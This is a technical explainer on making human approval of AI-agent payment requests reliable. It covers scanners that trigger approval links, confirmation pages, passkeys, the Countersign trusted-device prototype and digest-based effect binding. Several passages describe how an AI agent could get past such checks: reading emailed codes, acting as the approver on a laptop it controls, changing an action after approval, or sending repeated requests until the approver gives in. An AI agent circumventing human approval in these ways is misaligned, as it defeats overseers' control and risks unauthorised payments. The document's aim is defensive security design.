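The company could make the filter stricter, since a rejected click usually causes only a delay while the gate repeats the request. But the stricter filter might reject every answer from a finance manager whose clicks always pass through a security company's servers.

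### Errors behind one mail gateway

The 15 errors probably wouldn't be spread evenly. According to Spotler, a marketing software company, business marketers report that whole groups of addresses at one organisation click the same link immediately after an email goes out. The company also mentions unwanted unsubscribes, which suggests that some of these visits changed people's chosen settings.

Clicks cluster like this because a company's employees usually receive their email through the same gateway. The gateway's scanner uses the same settings for many of them, connects from the same networks and sends similar user-agent strings. A filter that misses one of the scanner's visits will probably miss the others.

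Suppose the 300 scanned emails in the example went to 20 companies, 15 to each. The filter recognises the scanners at 19 of them but not the new one at the twentieth. It catches 95% of the scanned emails overall but none at the twentieth company. The scanner there answers all 15 requests, and if they all went to the finance manager, all 15 false decisions are recorded under that manager's name.

A company therefore can't learn much about its own risk from an average catch rate, because a filter that works well on visits from Safe Links might catch none from another company's scanner.

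Clustering also weakens the rule that two people must approve a large payment, because two managers at the same company probably have the same scanner. If the filter doesn't recognise that scanner, the scanner can supply both approvals. If misses were independent, a filter that missed 5% of scanner visits would miss both managers' scanners only 0.25% of the time.

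## Making a link open a page instead of recording a decision

An approval link can open a confirmation page that shows the request and records a decision only when the approver presses a button. Scanners and unfurlers can then open the link any number of times without releasing a payment, so the approval gate doesn't need to recognise software.

### What the HTTP specification requires

The web's rules already call for this design. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current HTTP specification (RFC 9110), defines a safe method as one that is essentially read-only. GET is a safe method, but POST is not. HEAD, which fetches the technical information about a page without the page itself, is also safe.

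The distinction exists so that crawlers, and programs that load pages in advance, can work "without fear of causing harm". A safe request may still have side effects, such as the log entry most servers make for every visit or the money an advertiser may owe when someone opens its advertisement. But the sender didn't request those effects and isn't accountable for them. An approval gate can therefore log that something opened the link at 14:02:05, but it shouldn't treat that visit as the finance manager's decision to pay $40,000.

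The specification makes the site's owner responsible for this. In its example, the owner of an address ending in "page?do=delete" must disable the deletion for any request that uses a safe method. n8n's approval links have the same form, ending in "approved=true". Fielding warns of "unfortunate side effects" when automated programs send a GET request to every address they find, which is roughly what a link scanner does.

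### The Google Web Accelerator

Web developers learned in May 2005 that software can trigger a link's action without the user clicking it. Google had just released Web Accelerator, which loaded the pages behind links before the user clicked them, and on some sites loading a link deleted or cancelled something. Gruber (2005) quotes Jason Fried of 37signals, whose service Backpack was affected, as writing that Google was "essentially clicking every link on the page".

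Two common precautions did not stop the accelerator. Many sites had a script that asked "Are you sure?" when someone clicked a delete link, but the accelerator fetched the address without clicking, so the question never appeared. Other sites put delete links behind a login, which kept out public crawlers but not the accelerator, because it worked for people who had already logged in. An approval gate that relied on the same precautions would have the same weakness, because its server would still accept a plain GET request as a decision.

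In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) at first defended the sites. Under the HTTP specification of the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve information, and in internet standards that phrase allows exceptions for good reasons. Willison thought a login was a good enough reason, but changed position after readers pointed out that a malicious web page could misuse a logged-in person's session. The current specification leaves less room for Willison's original argument, because under it owners "must" disable the action.

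### How email solved the problem for unsubscribe links

Unsubscribe links have the same fault. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, a blog post from the security company Agilicus, describes a corporate email scanner that opened unsubscribe links and removed several people from a mailing list as soon as they were added. The people denied having unsubscribed.

A marketing email can also carry an unsubscribe address in a header called List-Unsubscribe. Anti-spam software often fetches every address in the headers, and *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) says that senders have no mechanical way to tell these requests from a person's. Many senders therefore added a confirmation page. The page prevented accidental unsubscribes but made unsubscribing harder, and people who find it too hard tend to report the message as junk. It also hindered mail providers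 that wanted to unsubscribe a user who had just reported a message, because their software would have had to interpret each sender's page.

Levine and Herkula's standard, RFC 8058, solves this by giving the action its own kind of request:

1. The sender puts a web address in the List-Unsubscribe header. The address identifies the recipient and the list, and should include a string that is hard to forge.
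2. The sender adds another header, List-Unsubscribe-Post, which always contains the text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click".
3. The sender signs both headers with DKIM, a standard for digital signatures on email.
4. When the recipient chooses to unsubscribe, the mail provider sends a POST request to the address, with that fixed text as its body. It must leave out cookies and login details.
5. The sender's server removes the recipient from the list without asking for confirmation. It must not redirect the request to another address, because many browsers have turned redirected POST requests into GET requests.

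A scanner that opens the same address with a GET request gets an ordinary web page. The server uses the request's method and body to distinguish inspecting the link from using it, so it doesn't have to infer whether the visitor is a person or a scanner.

The standard fixes the body so that an attacker can't use the mechanism to fill in forms on other people's websites. An earlier draft, *Signalling one-click functionality for list email headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2016), reduced the body to a single field and only advised against sending cookies, which the final standard prohibits.

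However, the POST request doesn't prove that a person acted. It usually comes from the mail provider's server, and the receiving server generally can't determine where it came from. The standard forbids providers to send the request without the user's consent, but lets them decide when and how to get it. It also mentions providers that automatically unsubscribe closed or abandoned mailboxes, which have no user left to ask.

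This arrangement is reasonable for newsletters, since a mistake only means that someone loses a newsletter. If an approval gate handled payments the same way, the mail provider would become a relay bot, and the gate would depend on the provider having asked the finance manager.

### A safer approval page

For payments, the confirmation page that RFC 8058 avoids is worth the extra click. A safe version of the $40,000 request would work like this:

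1. The gate emails the finance manager a single link, "Review this payment", instead of separate Approve and Reject links. The link contains a token for this request.
2. Anything that opens the link sends a GET request. The server checks the token and returns a page with the supplier, bank account and amount, along with Approve and Reject buttons. It may log the visit, but the request stays open and the token stays unused.
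3. The page's form contains a hidden value that the server issued for it, which makes it harder for another website to submit the form from the manager's browser.
4. When the manager presses a button, the browser sends a POST request with the token, the hidden value and the decision.
5. The server checks that both values are valid, that the token hasn't expired and that the request is still open. It then stores the decision and marks the token as used in one operation, so that two POST requests arriving together can't both succeed.
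6. The server directs the browser to a separate results page. Reloading that page sends a GET request and doesn't submit the decision again.
7. If the same POST request arrives a second time, the server shows the existing decision and releases nothing.

The last step is necessary because people double-click and connections fail. Fielding says programs should not automatically resend a POST request unless they have a way to determine that repeating it is harmless, but notes that some rely on guesswork.

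In the earlier timeline, the scanner would have received a page at 14:02:05 and the payment would have waited. When the finance manager read the message at 14:47 and didn't recognise the bank account, the Reject button would still have worked. The page also helps a manager who taps the link on a phone just to see the invoice, because opening the link now only displays the invoice.

The buttons have to submit a form. If "Yes, approve" is a link styled as a button, Mimecast's most thorough scan could open it, since that scan follows every link on a page. The server should also accept decisions only by POST, rather than just refusing GET, because HEAD is also a safe method and http.dev's *HTTP Methods* lists a newer one, QUERY.

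Several companies have made changes of this kind. At the sign-in company Auth0, a scanner's GET request could use up the link for verifying an email address. According to Auth0's *Safelinks process*, a change to this behaviour has applied to all customers since July 2022. Maksym's later complaint concerned a different email, the one for unblocking accounts, so a company that fixes one kind of link still has to check the others.

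The sign-in software company Descope shows the button only to visitors that look like scanners and lets everyone else straight through. This saves people a click, but any scanner the software doesn't recognise also gets through, so the design has the same weakness as a filter. An approval gate should show the button to everyone.

A new page also doesn't correct old records. Suped's *Why are email security filters auto-clicking links in opt-in emails with Javascript* (2025), a guide from an email software company, recommends finding the sign-ups that scanners may have confirmed, keeping the original logs and asking those people to confirm again. A company can't seek new approval for a payment it has already made, but it can check whether the approver remembers approving it.

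### Pages that submit themselves

Some developers wanted the protection of a POST request without the extra click, so they built a page with a script that submitted a form as soon as the page loaded. A person's browser would run the script, but a scanner that only fetched the page wouldn't.

In June 2019, a developer wrote that a self-submitting form had stopped a customer's mail scanner from using up sign-in links. In June 2021, another developer replied that a Microsoft product now seemed to be running the scripts behind such forms and submitting them.

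Neither developer posted a log, but *Shifting Cyber Norms*, a blog post by the builder of a site for following the Dutch parliament, includes one. A user kept seeing a message that a sign-in link had already been used. The log shows a POST request from a Microsoft network address, with a misleading user-agent string, that received a 55-byte reply. The user's own request then failed with a 28-byte reply. Microsoft's scanner had loaded the page and run its script, which sent the first POST request.

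The blogger objects that Microsoft broke a long-standing convention that software could send GET requests freely but not POST requests. The post also gives the case for Microsoft, that the scanner only opened a link and the site's own script sent the POST request. The second view is more useful for an approval gate. Once scanners run scripts, a page that submits itself records a decision on every visit, just as a one-click link does, even though it uses a POST request.

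### Crawlers that behave like people

When the blog post appeared, Microsoft's scanner didn't seem to press buttons, but the post's author thought it was "only a matter of time" before it did. Researchers have since built crawlers that press buttons, because many phishing sites now hide their harmful content until the visitor does something.

*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, examines 5,181 malicious emails that employees of five companies reported in 2024. The researchers used a crawler called CrawlerBox, which opens links in a real Chrome browser, runs the scripts on the page and simulates mouse movements. They don't describe it submitting forms, and 235 of the emails led to pages that needed a specific interaction, such as solving an image puzzle. If CrawlerBox visited an approval page that submits itself, it would probably record a false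 decision, but it probably wouldn't on a page with an ordinary button.

*TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does submit forms. One language model looks at a picture of the email and chooses the main link, the one the sender most wants the reader to click. Another model gets the text of the message and controls a browser. Its instructions are to act like an ordinary user, including clicking obvious buttons and filling in forms with an invented person's details. In one recorded session, it entered a made-up login on a fake website, which sent the details to an outside server.

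On an approval page, the obvious button is Approve. The page doesn't ask for personal details, so the invented identity wouldn't prevent an approval. The researchers give an urgent invoice payment as an example of useful context from an email. They started their tests from web addresses rather than whole emails, so the results don't show how well the system chooses links.

TraceScope is designed to run only when someone reports a message or a simpler filter can't confidently classify a link. Examining a typical link costs about $0.24. The companies in Boulila and colleagues' study receive more than 60 million emails a month, so if each email contained one link, checking them all would cost over $14 million a month.

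But harmless links do reach such systems. In a two-week trial, security analysts sent TraceScope 71 links that still worked, and 25 of them were harmless. If the finance manager reported the $40,000 request as phishing, a crawler like TraceScope could open the confirmation page and press Approve while investigating it.

### Browser signals, CAPTCHAs and typed codes

Developers can add further checks to the button, but software can pass many of them.

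A browser marks each click or key press as real input or as generated by a script on the page. An approval page could accept only real input, which would prevent one of its own scripts from pressing the button by mistake. This wouldn't reliably stop a crawler, because browsers accepted CrawlerBox's simulated mouse movements as real. The server also has to rely on the visitor's browser to report whether the input was real. Suped adds that requiring mouse or touch movements can exclude people who use a keyboard or assistive technology.

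**CAPTCHAs** are tests meant to separate people from programs, such as ticking a box or picking out images. CrawlerBox couldn't solve image puzzles, but it passed Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to them, without any interaction. Cloudflare treated this as a vulnerability and paid the researchers a reward. TraceScope solved some checkbox and arithmetic tests, but it correctly identified only two of 12 phishing sites that hid behind such tests. In one case it read a minus sign as a plus. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

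A CAPTCHA could also make a genuine approval page look suspicious. Boulila and colleagues found Turnstile in 943 of 1,267 phishing emails designed to steal login details, about 74%. *Shifting Cyber Norms* warns that CAPTCHAs annoy users and may lead Microsoft to treat a site as malicious. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would show only that a person had solved a puzzle, which they might do just to see the invoice.

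The page could also require the approver to type in a short code from the email. Suped recommends this where a false confirmation would do more harm. A scanner that receives only the link doesn't have the code. TraceScope's browser model receives the text of the email, so it would have the code, but its instructions allow it to enter only an invented person's details. Another crawler that reads the email might be free to enter the code.

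Sending the code separately from the link is safer. Phishers do this to keep scanners out. Boulila and colleagues found 47 emails that led to a page asking for a code from a separate message. An AI agent that can read both messages could still combine the link and the code, so a device that requires the approver's touch is safer still.

### How much the button buys

The table shows what different visitors could do under four designs.

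| Visitor | Link records a decision | Page submits itself | Page with a button | Button and a separately sent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner or unfurler that only fetches pages | False decision | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Scanner that also runs scripts | False decision | False decision | No effect | No effect |
| Crawler that presses buttons | False decision | False decision | Possible false decision | No effect unless it has the code |
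| AI agent with the approver's mailbox and browser | Possible false decision | Possible false decision | Possible false decision | Possible if the code goes to the mailbox |

The button removes the largest known source of accidental approvals. In the earlier example of 1,000 approval emails, a filter let 15 false decisions through. A button reduces that to zero if the scanners only fetch pages and run scripts. The number stays at zero when an approver's company installs a new scanner, because the gate doesn't have to recognise the scanner.

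The remaining risk is software that presses buttons. Security crawlers that do this probably reach few approval emails today, given their cost and how their operators use them, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Personal AI agents with access to the approver's mailbox and browser are the more immediate concern.

Companies that sell the fix disagree about how much the button proves. Mapp's *Triple Opt-In to solve issue with Microsoft Safelinks*, a help page from a marketing software company, claims that it "ensures that the click is from a real user". Suped calls it "not an absolute human check", which fits the evidence from TraceScope better. A POST request from the button shows that a visitor opened the link and submitted a choice, but not that the visitor was the finance manager or even a person.

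## Tying the approval to a particular person

A confirmation page keeps most software from answering, but it accepts any person who has the link. In 2015 a certificate issuer made a similar mistake. A man noticed he could use a privileged address at live.fi, one of Microsoft's Windows Live domains, as an alias for his normal email account. According to Security Affairs' *Microsoft discovered a bogus SSL digital certificate for Live*, he obtained a certificate for live.fi from the issuer, Comodo. Microsoft (2015) warned that someone could use the certificate to impersonate the site. Comodo revoked it, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Blacklists Fake Windows Live SSL Certificate* quotes Microsoft blaming "a misconfigured privileged email account".

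A human made that request, so no test for software would have caught it, but he had no authority over live.fi. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, points out that some issuers grant a certificate to anyone who can use certain email addresses at a domain. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-090* (2025) gives this weakness as one reason for phasing out email checks. Reading a mailbox doesn't prove control of the domain, and a mailbox's owner can lose it to an intruder or delegate it without meaning to. All 27 certificate issuers and all three browser makers that voted supported the change.

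Approval of the $40,000 payment has the same weakness if the gate accepts a response from anyone who opens the emailed link. An assistant who looks after the finance manager's mailbox could press Approve in good faith.

### Who gets past each check

A bearer link with a confirmation page stops software that only opens pages, but not a crawler that presses buttons, an AI agent that can read the message, or anyone the manager forwards it to.

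Requiring a login ties the answer to an account. A crawler at the mail gateway can't sign in, and a colleague who receives the forwarded link has to use their own account, which the gate can refuse. But once the manager has signed in, someone else can answer if the computer is left unlocked, and a browser agent can work inside the same session. Asking for the password again just before a large payment addresses the unlocked computer, but not an agent that can fill in the manager's saved password.

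A chat button gives similar protection if the gate checks who pressed it, as n8n's newer Slack approvals do. But an agent that can use the manager's chat account can still answer, and a relay bot between the chat and the gate could misreport who pressed the button.

An emailed code may be weaker than a login, although it seems stronger. It stops a colleague who has only the link, or a scanner that doesn't have the code, but not the assistant who manages the mailbox or an agent with access to it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for signing people in to online services, prohibit email as a second channel for authentication because a password alone may open the mailbox and messages can be misdirected or intercepted.

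These rules cover signing in, not approving payments, but a gate that identifies the approver by an emailed code uses the code for the same purpose. NIST allows both channels to end on one device, provided the device doesn't leak information between them without the user's participation. An agent that reads a code in the inbox and enters it in the browser violates that condition.

### Passkeys and WebAuthn's two flags

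A passkey replaces the code with a cryptographic key that the manager never sees or types. Passkeys follow W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard usually called WebAuthn. An approval gate could use one like this:

1. When the finance manager registers, an authenticator creates a pair of keys for this one site. The authenticator can be a phone, a USB security key or part of a laptop. It keeps the private key and gives the gate the public key.
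2. When the payment needs approval, the gate sends a challenge, a piece of data that the authenticator must sign.
3. The manager touches the authenticator, enters a PIN or presents a fingerprint.
4. The authenticator signs the challenge together with the site's address and two flags, which indicate what kind of check it made.
5. The gate verifies the signature with the public key and reads the flags.

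The "user present" flag means that someone interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. This test doesn't check a fingerprint or PIN, so if the manager leaves a USB security key in the computer, anyone at the desk can pass the test.

The "user verified" flag means that the authenticator also checked something such as a PIN, fingerprint or face. A colleague at the desk would now need the PIN. The authenticator does the check itself and sends the gate only confirmation that it succeeded. W3C says that verification doesn't give the site "a concrete identification of the user". It indicates that the same user returned, but that "user" may be several people who share a PIN or have all registered fingerprints on one device. The manager's name in the approval record therefore depends on whoever linked the passkey to the account.

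A developer can easily end up with the weaker check because WebAuthn, by default, requests verification only if possible. A gate that depends on verification must therefore require it explicitly and check the "verified" flag. If the manager registered with just a touch, W3C also advises the site to ask for another proof as strong as verification before relying on that flag.

Neither flag proves consent, which W3C defines as agreeing to what one has been asked, including reading and understanding the prompts. NIST has a narrower requirement, authentication intent, that the person respond explicitly to each request, which makes it harder for malware to use an authenticator without its owner's knowledge. A touch can meet that requirement even if the manager thinks they are signing in to something else.

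The protection also depends on where the key is kept. WebAuthn allows an authenticator to be only software on an ordinary computer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that a passkey on the agent's own machine gives no independent protection, although it would count as a separate factor in an ordinary login. The paper applies the same reasoning to an app that generates login codes from a secret the agent can read.

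A separate phone can move both the key and the question out of the agent's reach. An agent on the manager's laptop might cause a request to appear on the phone, but it couldn't answer it. The second device adds little protection if the same agent also runs on the phone, since Breckenridge and colleagues point out that phone agents commonly operate other apps through accessibility tools, which can read the screen and enter taps.

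### When an agent controls the approver's computer

Breckenridge and colleagues also studied what any approval system could achieve if an agent had taken over the approver's computer. They call a system that would still work in that case "inalienable human-in-the-loop". "Human-in-the-loop" is the usual term for having a person approve an agent's actions, and "inalienable" means that the agent can't take that approval away from the person.

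Their basic model has three parties, which in the payment example are the finance manager, the manager's laptop and the approval gate. The agent controls the laptop completely, and every message between the manager and the gate passes through the laptop. The gate is honest and carries out exactly the action the manager approved.

An approval system in this model has three parts. Enrolment gives the gate a verification key, *vk*. An approval session for a message *m*, such as "Pay this supplier $40,000", produces a proof, *π*. A verification function then accepts or rejects the proof. The system needs two properties:

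- **Completeness** means that when everyone follows the procedure, nobody interferes and the manager approves *m*, the gate receives a proof that it accepts.
- **Approval-binding** means that the gate never accepts a proof for *m* unless the manager received a request for *m* and approved it. In symbols, if Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) = 1, then Approved(*m*) = 1.

Either property is easy to get without the other. A gate that rejects everything is approval-binding, and one that accepts everything is complete. The researchers prove that no system can have both if the manager can reach the gate only through the agent's laptop. Their argument goes like this:

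1. Take any complete system. It prescribes what the manager should send when approving a payment.
2. The agent runs a program on the laptop that follows those same instructions and always answers yes.
3. The laptop delivers the gate's messages to this program, and the real manager sees nothing.
4. The gate has no other source of information, so it receives exactly what it would have received in a genuine approval.
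5. Because the system is complete, the gate accepts. The manager never approved the payment, so the system isn't approval-binding.

Better cryptography on the laptop doesn't help. The theorem would hold even for a person who could do cryptographic calculations in their head, because the agent could do the same calculations.

It assumes that the manager starts without a secret that only they and the gate know. A password chosen earlier on a clean computer would be such a secret. But the manager has to type it into the laptop to use it, and the agent could then keep a copy.

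A more serious objection is that few agents control a whole computer. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such control is a strong assumption. They defend it by pointing to cases in which agents escaped restricted environments and to the growing number of devices with agents built in. Still, the assumption won't hold at every company. The purchasing agent might run on a server and have no access to the manager's laptop. A login on that laptop would then still be useful evidence. The theorem becomes relevant when the manager installs a personal agent that could take over the laptop.

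### What a trusted device needs

To get around the impossibility result, the system needs a fourth party that the agent doesn't control. This could be a phone, a hardware wallet (a small device that holds cryptocurrency keys) or secure hardware inside the laptop. It could also be a bank branch where people deal with staff in person.

Adding such a device isn't enough. Messages to and from it may still pass through the laptop, so the researchers worked out which connections need protection. A connection is confidential if the agent can't read it, and authentic if the agent can't alter or forge messages on it. A system with both properties exists if and only if the following holds:

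(device → person is confidential **or** person → device is authentic) **and** (service → device is confidential **or** device → service is authentic)

The device can tie the approval to the manager in either of two ways. It might show the manager the payment with a fresh code that the agent can't see, and sign the payment only after the manager types that code into the laptop. Or the manager might confirm the payment on the device itself, through an input that the agent can't operate.

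If that input is a single button, the device also needs a trusted display, meaning a screen outside the agent's control that shows what will be done. Pressing a button doesn't specify what the manager is approving, so if the laptop supplies the description, the manager could agree to one payment while the device signs another.

At enrolment, the manager's device creates a key pair, and the public key reaches the gate through the laptop. The gate can't tell from the key alone whether it came from the device or from the agent, so the device must attest to it. An attestation is a statement that the key was created in genuine hardware, signed with another key that can be traced to the manufacturer. It can also state the rules for using the key, such as requiring a fingerprint each time. NIST recommends that US federal agencies use attestation to check the authenticators in their own systems.

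A bank can solve this problem without attestation by writing the key into a payment card and delivering the card to the customer. The key never passes through the laptop, so the agent can't replace it.

The model contains only one human and one device, linked by assumption. A real company has to establish that link before it can rely on the finance manager's name in the record, perhaps by enrolling the phone at a time when no agent could have taken over the manager's computer. The manager could also hand the enrolled phone to a colleague. The colleague could then approve actions in the manager's name unless every approval required a biometric check and the colleague's fingerprint wasn't registered on the phone.

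### Approvers who want an agent to answer

So far the manager has wanted to keep control of approvals. But a manager with 50 requests waiting might prefer to let an agent answer them, like the manager who set up a mail rule to send "approved". Someone might also approve a questionable payment and later blame the agent.

Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of protection. The weak version works if the manager doesn't help the agent get around the approval step, while the strong version works even if the manager tries to. For the strong version, the manager must be unable to extract the signing key or otherwise let the agent use it, and unable to switch off the physical confirmation.

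The table gives the researchers' ratings of several devices.

| Device | Weak version | Strong version | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email or text message | No | No | An agent may be able to read the code. |
| Authenticator app that generates six-digit codes | No | No | The app doesn't show the action, and its secret first appears on the computer. |
| Push-approval app such as Duo Mobile | No | No | The service gets no proof that the key belongs to the genuine app. |
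| USB security key without a screen | No | No | The key can't show what it is signing. |
| Bank card reader with its own keypad | Yes | No | The customer can give an agent the use of the card and PIN. |
| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen and keypad | Yes | Yes | It has a trusted display and input, and its attested key can't leave the device. |
| Android phone or Ledger hardware wallet running the researchers' app | Yes | Yes | The app uses the device's attestation and requires physical confirmation. |

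The USB security key gets a "no" even though its private key is attested and can't leave the hardware. The device confirms that someone pressed the button, but it relies on the computer to describe the payment.

The rating for push-approval apps is stricter than some companies need. A company that trusted Duo to check every phone, display the right text and report the answer honestly could get strong protection on Android. But the company couldn't verify any of this itself, and it would have no independent proof to give an auditor.

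Even the strong version relies on the agent being unable to physically touch the device. A determined manager could build a machine to press the button, though that takes more effort than setting up a mail rule and would be hard to blame on the agent afterwards. The manager can also approve every request without reading it, and the proof would be just as valid.

### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype called Countersign to show that existing devices can meet these requirements. It runs on Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets. On Android, an approval gate would use it as follows:

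1. At enrolment, the gate sends the phone a challenge. The phone creates a key pair in secure hardware and returns the public key with an attestation that leads back to Google.
2. The gate checks that the private key can't leave the hardware, that the Countersign app created it, and that each use requires authentication by the phone's user. A separate Google service reports whether the app matches the published version and whether the phone's operating system is unmodified.
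3. For each payment, the app displays the request and prevents other apps from drawing over it.
4. The manager confirms with a biometric such as a fingerprint. The sensor sends its reading straight to secure hardware, so other software can't imitate it.
5. The phone signs the exact text that the app displayed. The gate verifies the signature and a fresh report on the phone's condition before it releases the payment.

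The researchers tested all three versions on physical devices, from enrolment to approval. The code is fairly small, at about 1,000 lines for the service and 150 for each app, not counting supporting code. The tests show that the design can run, but not how well people would use it, because the researchers didn't study whether approvers read or understand the requests.

The phone's display is one of the prototype's weaker points. The secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched but not what was on the screen, so the prototype relies on the app and the operating system to link the two. Android once had a feature, Protected Confirmation, in which isolated hardware displayed the message and signed it. It was little used and expensive to maintain, and Android has since deprecated it. A Ledger wallet avoids this dependence because it controls its own screen and buttons.

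The iPhone version requires more trust because Apple's attestation doesn't show whether the phone has been jailbroken, meaning that its built-in restrictions have been removed. The attestation also can't certify that the signing key requires a biometric, so the gate has to rely on the app for that. Countersign therefore provides the strong version on an iPhone only if the operating system is intact, which the gate can't check.

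On both Android phones and iPhones, attestation describes the device at a particular moment. Countersign requests a new report with each approval on Android, but Apple issues its attestation only once. Phone attestation also depends on Google's or Apple's servers being available, while a Ledger wallet needs its manufacturer's certificate only during setup.

NIST warns that a face scan by a phone's front camera doesn't always establish intent, because the camera may capture the owner's face while they are using the phone for something else. A manager reading the $40,000 request is already looking at the phone, so an approval app that accepts a face scan should also require a deliberate action, such as pressing a button.

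A company can't add Countersign to a service from outside, because the service itself has to verify the proofs. Push-approval apps might need only modest changes, since they already have most of the necessary parts. Breckenridge and colleagues urge the makers of these apps to add a mode that meets the full requirements.

### Agent Authenticator

Some proposals give the agent its own identity as well as checking the human's. *Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a separate program that holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. The finance manager would use a passkey to sign a "mandate", a statement of which services the agent may use, what it may do there, when the permission ends and which actions need fresh approval.

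If the mandate allowed the purchasing agent to check invoices but required approval for payments, the agent could read the invoice without interrupting anyone. For the $40,000 payment, the program would send a summary to the manager's device. The manager's passkey would then sign a value calculated from that request, so nobody could reuse the approval for another payment.

The signed request also has one flag for actions within the mandate and another for actions that a human specifically approved. An auditor could therefore distinguish the manager's standing permission from a decision about this payment.

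Agent Authenticator had no complete implementation when Santhanalakshmi Ganesan published it in November 2026. It has only an informal security argument and no measurements of speed or ease of use. Countersign has working code and a formal proof of the conditions it is meant to satisfy, although the proof doesn't cover all of the code.

The two designs also address different threats. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator control of the agent's computer, while Breckenridge and colleagues assume the agent controls the whole machine. Agent Authenticator uses ordinary passkeys and requires no changes to authenticators, so companies might find it easier to adopt. But it recommends, rather than requires, that the approver's passkey stay on one device. If the passkey is also on the agent's laptop and the approver uses it there, the approval loses the protection of a separate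 device.

### Devices, delays and tired approvers

Most finance managers already have a phone, but a hardware wallet or a security key with a screen is another thing to buy and carry. A company may also find it hard to require an approver at another firm to use one.

In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, approval on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own computer. The approvers were simulated people and language models, so the result doesn't show how real managers would behave. The researchers also assumed that the confirmation code could be trusted, and a phone should help most when the agent can control that code. A company that can keep the code out of the agent's reach might reasonably do without the phone for some actions.

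Approving on a separate device also takes time. NIST requires people to complete this kind of authentication within ten minutes, but approval requests may arrive overnight or during a flight. The gate can hold the payment as long as necessary and start the ten minutes only when the manager opens the request. The supplier still has to wait, so urgent payments need a deputy with an enrolled device.

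If the manager loses the phone, Countersign offers no way to recover the key. The manager has to enrol a replacement and can't approve anything in the meantime. Countersign offers no backup that the manager could copy, because the manager could then also give the key to an agent, which would reduce the strong version to the weak one.

This makes the replacement procedure as important as the approval. If an emailed code is enough to enrol a new phone, anyone who can read the manager's mailbox might be able to enrol one and give approvals as the manager. NIST's ban on emailed codes doesn't cover account recovery, so a company could follow the rule for sign-ins and still have this weakness. Enrolling the new phone in person is slower but doesn't rely on email. The manager could also enrol a spare device in advance.

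Approval fatigue is harder to fix. NIST no longer accepts sign-in prompts in which people compare two codes and press "approve", because some approve without comparing them. Others approve just to stop the repeated requests. NIST now requires the person to carry a code from one channel to the other, for example by typing a number from the computer into the phone.

That makes an absent-minded tap less likely. But the finance manager doesn't start any of the purchasing agent's requests, so an unexpected one looks normal, whereas someone who receives a sign-in prompt they didn't start has a reason to be suspicious.

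Kodathala and colleagues tested repeated requests against a system that required a passkey on a phone and limited the number of requests. The simulated human approver still gave in between 45% and 60% of the time. These figures depend on how the researchers modelled the person, so they aren't an estimate of how often real approvers would give in. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan also leaves open whether people would review the prompts carefully.

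The gate can merge duplicate requests, limit how many are waiting and block an agent after several refusals. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on the number of requests within a single run in any of the seven agent frameworks where they could measure this, so developers may have to add these controls themselves. They can also reserve phone approval for payments as large as the $40,000 one and let fixed rules handle routine purchases, because a manager who has to present a fingerprint 50 times a day will probably stop reading the requests.

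## Tying the approval to the action that was shown

A fingerprint on an enrolled phone is strong evidence that the finance manager approved something, but it doesn't prove that the manager approved the payment that went out. The manager decides based on what the screen shows, while the approval gate pays according to the values it holds at that moment, and ordinary software can make those values differ from the ones on the screen.

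### How the request and the payment come apart

The agent that requests approval often writes the description of the action too. The purchasing agent might describe the $40,000 payment as "October invoice from our usual supplier" because it overlooked the new bank account on the invoice. If the account number isn't on the screen, the manager can't catch the mistake.

A relay bot can also drop details that the gate sent. If it shortens messages to fit a phone notification, the manager may see only "Approve supplier payment, $40,000?" Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of leaving details out, using simulated approvers and agents that attempted unwanted actions. When the screen showed only the payee and the amount, 20% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 6% when it showed everything.

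Even a complete description can go out of date. While the payment waits, another program might update the supplier's bank details, or the agent might submit a corrected version of the request. In an audit of tools for building agents, Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight approval mechanisms for such changes, and four of them let the action change after it was approved.

### Effect binding

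Effect binding makes an approval valid only for the exact action and values that the person approved. For the $40,000 payment, it could work like this:

1. The gate writes the payee, bank account, amount and currency in a fixed form, so that "$40,000" and "40000.00 USD" produce the same text.
2. It runs that text through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.
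3. It stores the text and the digest, and shows the manager the payment as the stored text describes it.
4. The manager approves, and the manager's phone signs the digest together with the request's ID.
5. Just before paying, the gate computes the digest again from the values it is about to use.
6. If the two digests match, the gate pays. Otherwise it refuses and asks for a new approval.

In symbols, the manager approves

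*h* = SHA-256(*F*(payee, account, amount, currency))

where *F* puts the values in the fixed form. The gate pays only if the same calculation on the current values gives *h* again.

Suppose one digit of the account number changes between the approval and the payment. The details and digests below are invented, and the digests are shortened.

| | Approved at 14:47 | About to be paid at 15:50 |
|---|---|---|
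| Payee | Halden Paper | Halden Paper |
| Account | 20417735 | 20417785 |
| Amount | 40000.00 USD | 40000.00 USD |
| Digest | 9f3c…a1 | 04be…7d |

The gate compares the digests, finds that they differ and doesn't pay, whether the new digit came from an attacker, a typing error or a genuine correction by the supplier. The digests don't show which value changed, but the gate still has the original text and can show the manager both versions.

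Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up that goes slightly further. It carries out the stored action, so it doesn't rely on the agent to supply the values later. If the agent sends different values, the gateway refuses the request. In scripted tests, four kinds of change or reuse after approval succeeded every time when the approval didn't name the action, but none succeeded against Agent Step-Up.

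The digest protects only the fields it includes. If the developer leaves out the account number, the altered payment in the table passes. Agent Step-Up therefore includes every field of the action in the digest. It rejects any request that contains a field it doesn't recognise, instead of adding that field to the digest.

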